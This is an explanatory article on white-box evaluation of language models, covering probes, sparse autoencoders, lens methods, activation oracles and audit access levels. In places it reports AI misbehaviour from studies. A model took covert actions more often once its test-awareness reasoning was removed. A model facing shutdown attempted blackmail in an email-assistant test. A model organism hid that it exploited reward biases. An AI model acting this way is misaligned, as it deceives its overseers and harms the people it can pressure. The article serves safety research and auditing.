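# White-box evaluation of language models: reading representations, characterising behaviour and recovering data

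## What can an evaluator learn with access to a model's internals?

White-box evaluation examines a language model's internals as well as its answers to prompts, which are all that a black-box evaluator sees. The internals include the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text) and its gradients (measures of how much an output would change if one of those numbers changed). Evaluators use this access to look for things that the answers may not show, such as a hidden trigger or a passage that the model memorised in training.

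### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, so "The river froze, so the ferry" might become seven. The model has a table of weights called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, so looking up the seven tokens gives seven vectors.

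These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: at "ferry", a head computes a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, so the vector at "ferry" can come to carry something about a frozen river. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one weight matrix, applying a non-linear function and multiplying by a second matrix. (The full equations are in the walk-through by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.)

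Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some details, the update fits on one line in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward network adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but connects all the layers. What one layer adds stays there unless another removes it. This makes the residual stream the obvious place to look, and much white-box work examines only that.

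After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, "stopped" might get 20% and "could" 15%. Software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations change. To get gradients, the evaluator also has to pick an output, such as the logit for "stopped", and compute how much it would change with a tiny change in each input, activation or weight. Ferrando and colleagues describe how the size of the gradient at each input token roughly measures that token's influence, though raw gradients are noisy, so researchers have built several corrections for them.

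For this seven-token prompt, the residual stream in a model of Gaperon's size contains about 917,000 numbers, counting it once after each layer (7 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers), while the visible answer is a single token. None of these numbers is labelled. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The thousandth number in the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, so the methods mostly look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

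### Why answers alone can mislead

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for the case for giving evaluators this access. At the time, as far as public information showed, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied mainly on prompts and answers. The paper's central objection is that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can show that none exists unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the system. Auditors also can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter.

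Backdoors are hard to find by guessing. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model switch language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token phrases, so an ordinary test set would contain the right one only by luck.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't get around this. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to be faithful to the reasoning that produced them. Models can also recognise that they are in a test: Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%, once experimenters removed its reasoning about being evaluated. (Apollo evaluates models for a living and is arguing for its own access, but the experiment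 is a direct one.)

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user's views, to illustrate what access to internals adds. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user has said they are conservative or liberal. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples and note that the answers look even-handed. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two groups of users apart. If no classifier can do it, the model has apparently not kept the information, so it can hardly tailor its answers to it.

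This argument is good but weaker in practice. When a classifier fails, the auditor can't tell whether the information is absent or the classifier is too simple. When it succeeds, that doesn't show that the information affects the model's answers, since a model may represent a user's politics and still answer everyone alike. Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect and still under development.

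Some auditors don't think an audit needs to explain how a system works. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply from a commercial algorithm auditor, argues that an audit should determine whether a system is harming people and leave the reasons to the engineers who fix it. It calls understanding a misleading goal and argues that records of how a system treated real people are better evidence than any theory of its workings. It also holds that if the system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, its underlying reasoning doesn't matter.

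For a hiring tool with years of decisions behind it, that seems mostly right. It works less well for an unreleased model, which has no records, and for a model that behaves differently when tested. Even when the concern is discrimination, tests can miss it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) simulated the use of language models in judicial trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They ran a standard black-box test, which rewrites the input to change the person's group and compares the decisions. They also ran their own test, which neutralises explicit markers of the group in the text and directly changes the model's internal representation of it. This changed the decisions substantially, even in settings where the black-box test had suggested little or no bias.

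The researchers anticipated the objection that no real application would push the activations in quite that way. They showed that a different black-box test, with other changes to the wording, also exposed bias that their standard test had missed. The bias could therefore be reached through ordinary text, and a better black-box test could have caught it, but the standard test's results gave no sign that a better one was necessary.

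### Reading, characterising, inverting

White-box methods fall into three families, according to what the evaluator wants to know.

*Reading representations* means finding out what information the activations hold. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations; the sycophancy example uses one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which people then try to interpret. Two more recent tools produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns that text back into an activation. All of these tools can show that information is present, but reading alone doesn't show that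 the model uses it.

*Characterising behaviour from the inside* means finding out what the model does, or would do, and which internal parts are responsible. The evaluator typically changes something and observes the result. For example, Cyberey and colleagues used a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change how strongly the model represents a concept. This category also includes model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed, and attacks that use gradients to search for inputs on which the model fails.

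*Inversion* works backwards from the model to text. "Model inversion" is an umbrella term for recovering information about a model's inputs or training data, and different papers use it for different tasks. In the older literature on machine-learning security, it usually means inferring sensitive facts about the training data. Work on language models also uses it for recovering a prompt.

Input inversion is the reconstruction of a model's input from its activations or output probabilities. If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot, the activations carry the letter's contents while the model processes it, and someone who obtains them, or the output probabilities, may be able to rebuild the text, even if the letter was never in any training set. Training-data extraction recovers text that the model was trained on. If the letter was on a public web page and a developer collected it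 for training, any trace of it remains in the weights after training, and someone may be able to make the model reproduce it years later. Membership inference is a narrower task, in which the evaluator already has the letter and wants to know only whether it was in the training data.

Recovering a model's inputs from its activations is a different task from recovering its training data. An evaluator could recover every prompt from the activations of a model that had memorised none of its training data, so a result about recovering inputs is not evidence about training data. The word "inversion" in a headline could refer to either task.

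### What each method needs

Evaluators rarely get every kind of access at once. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, grey-box access (a limited view of the internals), white-box access and "outside-the-box" access (training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have all the documents and no access to the model, or the reverse.

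| Access | What the evaluator sees | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Test sets, hand-written attacks, prompting for memorised text |
| Output probabilities | A probability for each possible next token | Measuring rare outputs, probability-guided attacks, many membership inference tests, some input inversion |
| Activations | The vectors inside the model for a given text | Probes, SAEs, activation oracles, NLAs, input inversion; steering, if the evaluator can also change the vectors |
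| Weights and gradients | The model's parameters and its sensitivity to each of them | Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning with any objective, full model diffing |
| Training data and documentation | Datasets, code, methods, internal results | Data audits, checking whether test questions were in the training set, confirming membership inference |

Even the step from outputs to probabilities is worth a lot. If a model begins its answer with some dangerous token once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who can only sample will need about 10,000 runs to expect to see it once. An evaluator with the probabilities can read the figure off a single run. (This works for an output one can name in advance. It is less help with a broad category like "deceptive answers", which can take endless forms.)

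Gradients also make searching more efficient, because they indicate which change to an input would move the model towards failure. This is harder with text because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. Evaluators can instead attack the model's activations, which vary continuously. Casper and colleagues argue that a model which withstands these latent-space attacks gives stronger assurance than one which has only withstood adversarial prompts. However, these attacks may find failures that no actual text could cause.

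An evaluator with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which suggests that the safety training had hidden harmful capabilities without removing them. Evaluators can use fine-tuning to check for such hidden capabilities before release.

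Access to training data can't replace access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture and the rest of the training process, and that these may differ in accuracy, fairness or nearly anything else. The paper concludes that an audit needs at least the ability to query the trained model. It compares querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

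Papers define these access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues, in their table, reserve fine-tuning for white-box access and a restricted form of it, in which auditors run white-box methods remotely but can't copy the model. Readers of an audit report therefore learn little from the term "grey-box" unless the auditors list what they could see and change. Most outside evaluators still get far less access than the lower rows of the table describe.

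### Scoring a detector

To find out whether these methods work, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They often create these cases by training a **model organism**, a model deliberately given a known flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company.

The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. If a probe for deception flags 10 of 1,000 honest conversations, its false positive rate is 1%. Charnock and colleagues use "false positive" more broadly, for an evaluation that overestimates a model's dangerous capabilities, and "false negative" for one that misses them.

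**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

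A detector with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless in practice, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the target is. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, a probe that catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Someone would then have to read all 1,089 flagged conversations, of which only about one in twelve is deceptive.

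## How is information read out of a model's activations?

To build a probe, an evaluator needs labelled examples. For example, to test whether a model represents the difference between harmless and harmful requests, they collect a few hundred of each, run them through the model and save the residual stream vector at one layer, usually at the last token. Each request is now a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the evaluator looks for a direction that separates the two groups.

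### Linear probes

The quickest recipe is the difference of means. The evaluator averages the vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_2 - \mu_1$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$, found by multiplying the matching numbers in $w$ and $h$ and adding up the results. The threshold is usually the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

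The method works the same way in two dimensions as in 4,096. If the activations for harmless requests average (1, 2) and those for harmful requests average (3, 1), the direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, (2, -1). The harmless average scores 2 - 2 = 0 and the harmful average scores 6 - 1 = 5, so the threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new request with the activation (2.8, 1.6) scores 5.6 - 1.6 = 4.0, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

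Logistic regression also ends up with a direction, but it learns one by trial and correction:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If it produced the same direction as above, with $b = -2.5$, the new request would get a probability of σ(1.5), or about 82%. Usually the direction is different, because training can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group.

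With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show that the activations encode the labelled property. Researchers penalise large weights to reduce overfitting, and they measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

### What a good score shows

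If a probe does well on new examples, the information is linearly available, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers it. Later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they could pick up the same information, but the probe doesn't show that they do.

A probe's high accuracy may not show that the model worked the information out. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself from simpler information in the activations, such as which word is at each position. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed what became the standard check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "river" might always be class 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, knowledge of language doesn't help with this control task, and a probe that does well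 on it has memorised each word's label. They defined **selectivity** as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

For part-of-speech tagging with the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% accuracy, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26 points, compared with 4.5 for the network. The network's low selectivity means it could have reached nearly the same score by memorising, which accuracy alone would not have shown. This is one reason most safety work uses linear probes.

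In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2022) reviewed about a decade of probing research and similarly concluded that a probe's accuracy needs a baseline, and that even a good comparison establishes only a correlation between the activation and the property.

Safety probes need controls of their own, because harmful and harmless examples tend to differ in many ways at once. If all the harmful requests in a dataset are short, a probe for harm may really be a probe for length. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built such a control for a probe that needs no labels. The underlying method, Contrast-Consistent Search, appends "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and trains a probe to minimise

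$$\big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its scores for the two versions. The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything: scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The hope is that the probe will find the model's view of what is true. But truth is not the only property that flips neatly between two versions of a statement, and the loss can't tell the candidates apart.

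Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 language models. Some pairs differed only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string, which removes the negation but keeps the extra token. The scores got worse in the models that had separated the pairs well, as they should if those probes had depended on the meaning of the negation. The scores did not worsen in this way in models that had separated the pairs less cleanly.

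### How far apart are safe and harmful content?

Some evaluators measure the distance between groups of activations directly, without training a classifier. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory that runs safety benchmarks on a model and then examines its activations. One of its measures, the separation score, is the distance between the average activation for safe content and the average for harmful content.

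Gemma-3-27B-IT has a separation score of 2,998.57, while Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct has a score of 1.89. Zhang and colleagues argue that both extremes are bad. They link Mistral's low separation to its 26.74% on Flames, a Chinese-language safety benchmark, because they say the model can't distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. They link Gemma's high separation to weak results on tasks that need finer judgement, including 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of recognising medical hallucinations. In their account, Gemma separates the two groups so widely that it distinguishes poorly between cases near the border.

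This reading relies heavily on raw distances. In the two-dimensional example, the averages are about 2.24 apart. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 would put them 2,240 apart, but a probe would make the same decisions. Models differ widely in the overall size of their activations, so distances are comparable across models only after dividing each one by the typical size or spread of that model's activations. A small gap between averages also doesn't imply that the groups overlap. A gap of 1.89 is enough to separate them if the points within each group are close enough together. Testing a probe on held-out examples would show whether the groups can be separated.

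On another internal measure, of how far a model uses separate neurons for fairness and privacy, GLM-4.5-Air did better than Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but its overall text safety score was lower than theirs, at 66.44%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's well-organised internals haven't yet translated into safe behaviour. The measure may also have little to do with safe behaviour, and comparing a handful of models that differ in size, training data and other respects can't show which explanation is right. DeepSight is useful for running the same diagnostics on many models, but its separation scores are not yet evidence that one model is safer than another.

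### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring directions without being told what they should mean. It first turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, then uses the list to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

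$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.)

For example, suppose the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and must reconstruct the activation (2.4, 1.8). It can do so perfectly using either the first two directions at strengths 2.4 and 1.8, or the third alone at strength 3. The penalty is 4.2λ for the pair and 3λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. If the model often adds multiples of (0.8, 0.6) to its activations to represent a feature such as legal language, the penalty encourages the autoencoder to learn that direction.

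A real autoencoder might have 65,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, with fewer than a hundred active on any one token. It has so many features because models appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help. The name is a guess, and it may fit those texts much better than texts that activate the feature less strongly.

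### Are they better than a simple probe?

If the features found by sparse autoencoders are the concepts a model actually works with, classifiers that use them should do well, particularly when training data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, under conditions where good features should help most: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training ones. Their baselines were standard classifiers on the raw activations, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. For each dataset they used validation data to choose the best method, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus autoencoder-based probes. The autoencoder-based probes did best on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

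Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a single safety task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of jailbreak absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

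The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's *reconstructions* of the activations, and these probes generalised worse too. This is the most informative result of the set because it suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmful intent before any classifier was applied. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but dispute how broadly they apply. Both teams had started with a concept and labelled examples of it, and in that setting a supervised probe should outperform an autoencoder. An autoencoder's advantage is that it can suggest a concept that nobody had listed.

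This seems right, and it gives evaluators a workable rule, which is to train a probe if they can name the concept and collect examples of it. But the claim that autoencoders help with discovery still needs to be tested against simpler methods in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a few uses closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple baselines then achieved similar results.

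### Reading activations as words

Another way to avoid choosing concepts in advance is to use the model's vocabulary as the labels. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream after some middle layer and treats it as though the model had already finished:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

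Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. The calculation gives a probability for every token, and the researcher reads the most probable ones. This method needs no training and almost no computation. It is reasonable for late layers because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector near the end already contains most of the final one. In earlier layers, the model may use quite different directions for the same concept, and the list often consists of fragments.

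The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a separate linear map for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the next token, but an evaluator can already see that token and wants to know the steps that led to it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed another correction at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector for a tiny change in one number of the earlier vector. The researchers calculate it on a thousand short texts and average over the texts, over the positions in them and over the effects on the current and later tokens:

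$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. Averaging over texts matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with its particular use of that word in that text.

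*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the direction for one token as $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the vector the model's final step uses to score token $t$. The dot product of $v_t$ with an activation is that token's score, up to rescaling. Each $v_t$ is therefore a linear probe for one token, with a direction that comes from the model's own sensitivities rather than from labelled data.

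The three lenses gave different readings on a colour question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the planet Mars before answering "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers and ranked "Mars" lower in its list. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step best on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

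### From reading to testing

A readout like this could still be a by-product that the model does not use, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the activations. They measured how much of an activation lay along each of two lens vectors, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

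The researchers considered another explanation, that the vector for "spider" already partly encodes "8". If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the model's depth, which supports the view that the model uses the concept of a spider to work out the number of legs.

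The researchers then built ordinary difference-of-means probes for the unspoken step in 90 prompts. They split each probe's direction into a small part that a few lens vectors could reproduce, roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens vectors. So most of what these probes detected had little effect on the answer, even though the probes had found the right concept.

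Two further experiments distinguish more clearly between information that can be read from a model's activations and information the model uses. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so the continuation didn't depend on this information even though it was readable in the same place.

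In the second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with line breaks in about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length. This time, by contrast, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. An empty readout therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent or unused.

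The researchers interpret these results through global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when many specialised processes can read it from a shared workspace. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic also published invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but point to differences from the brain, whose workspace relies on feedback loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication matters more to evaluators than the discussion of the theory, because the lens can be useful whether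 or not the theory fits.

### What the lens finds in an audit

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial scenarios. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

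The model still declined in the other 167 runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. The experiment compared removing these directions with removing nothing, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from general disruption. Removing 28 unrelated words would be a useful control.

The J-lens also revealed the flaws in two model organisms. One had learned to cater to the biases of the scoring systems used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readout even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's readout. Neither word appeared in the logit lens readout. The result is striking for a method that takes so little compute, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a long list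 that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens is enough to catch a misaligned model. Behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass it, as the line breaks did. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some later ones make no sense to a human reader. The lens vectors also never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

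Another limitation is that each lens vector stands for one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries and a concept without a one-token name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how its entries are related. Readers can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "user", "lie" and "protect" could describe a model lying to protect the user or one protecting itself from a user who lies.

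## Can activations be translated into plain sentences?

A sentence can express what a list of words leaves out, such as who is lying and whom the lie protects. Language models can write sentences, so several groups have trained one model to describe the activations of another. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation without being asked a question.

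### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned it to accept activations as part of its prompt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a model has understood a film review. They run the review through the original model and save the activations of three tokens at layer 18. They then give the oracle a prompt that consists of "Layer 18:", three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

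$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

$h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the saved one, and double bars mean a vector's length. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, keeping its direction, and adds it to $h_i$. For example, if $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a saved activation of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle take activations from any layer, whatever their size. The rest of the oracle then runs as usual and writes an answer.

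An oracle needs training examples with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million. Some came from conversations in which a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) set a behaviour for the model, such as acting like a pirate, and the question was about that behaviour. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In most, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it had received. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

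None of these activations came from a fine-tuned model, but auditors often want to know what a model learned from fine-tuning. To test whether the oracle could recover this, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them prompts containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle received the activations and answered questions like "What is this person's favorite food?" On three open-weight models it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was right 35% of the time.

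These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracle must have picked up something the model had learned in fine-tuning. The models themselves were also inconsistent when asked about the biographies, answering over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but doing little better than chance when the researchers reworded the questions as yes-or-no. The oracles did well at recovering secrets that researchers had planted in models.

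### What is the oracle reading?

Most of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. An evaluator who already has the text gains nothing from such an answer. The oracle is also a language model, so it may answer from what it learned in training without using the activation.

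*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a report by researchers in the MATS training programme, describes several attempts to rule this out with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. In the most direct attempt, the model under study solved some problems that were complete and others that lacked necessary information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the solutions to the complete problems and forced the same words into the solutions to the incomplete ones. They gave the oracle the activations from those words only and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle also answered that information was missing in 59% of the cases where none was.

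This is a good test of text inversion, because the nearby words were identical and only the model's state differed. What it can't settle is whether the activations at those few words carried the difference. A comparison on sycophancy gets closer to that question. Given a whole response, the oracle distinguished answers that had bent to the user's view from those that hadn't with an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. (The researchers scored the probe on its own training examples, so 0.77 is probably too high.)

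About half of the oracle's answers were so vague that they would have fitted almost any problem, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described the model as considering the arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". The oracle did better when it had a set of options to choose from. It picked the right reason for a change of course 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text, but the test had just 15 questions.

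An oracle can also miss information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether the oracle can put it into words. A post of the same title reports that when researchers built an oracle on top of a model that was hiding a word, the oracle rarely recovered the word. An oracle's failure to report anything suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious is there. Some of these problems may come from how oracles are trained. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better question-answer data, activations from several layers at once and training on text the model itself wrote.

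### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles can only train on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training on a different task, in which one model describes an activation and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, developed the method at about the same time as Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher.

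The verbalizer, a full copy of the model under study, writes the description as four or five short passages. Its prompt is a request to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one special token's embedding. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It processes the passages, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

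Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the model's processing.

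Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. Both are trying to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

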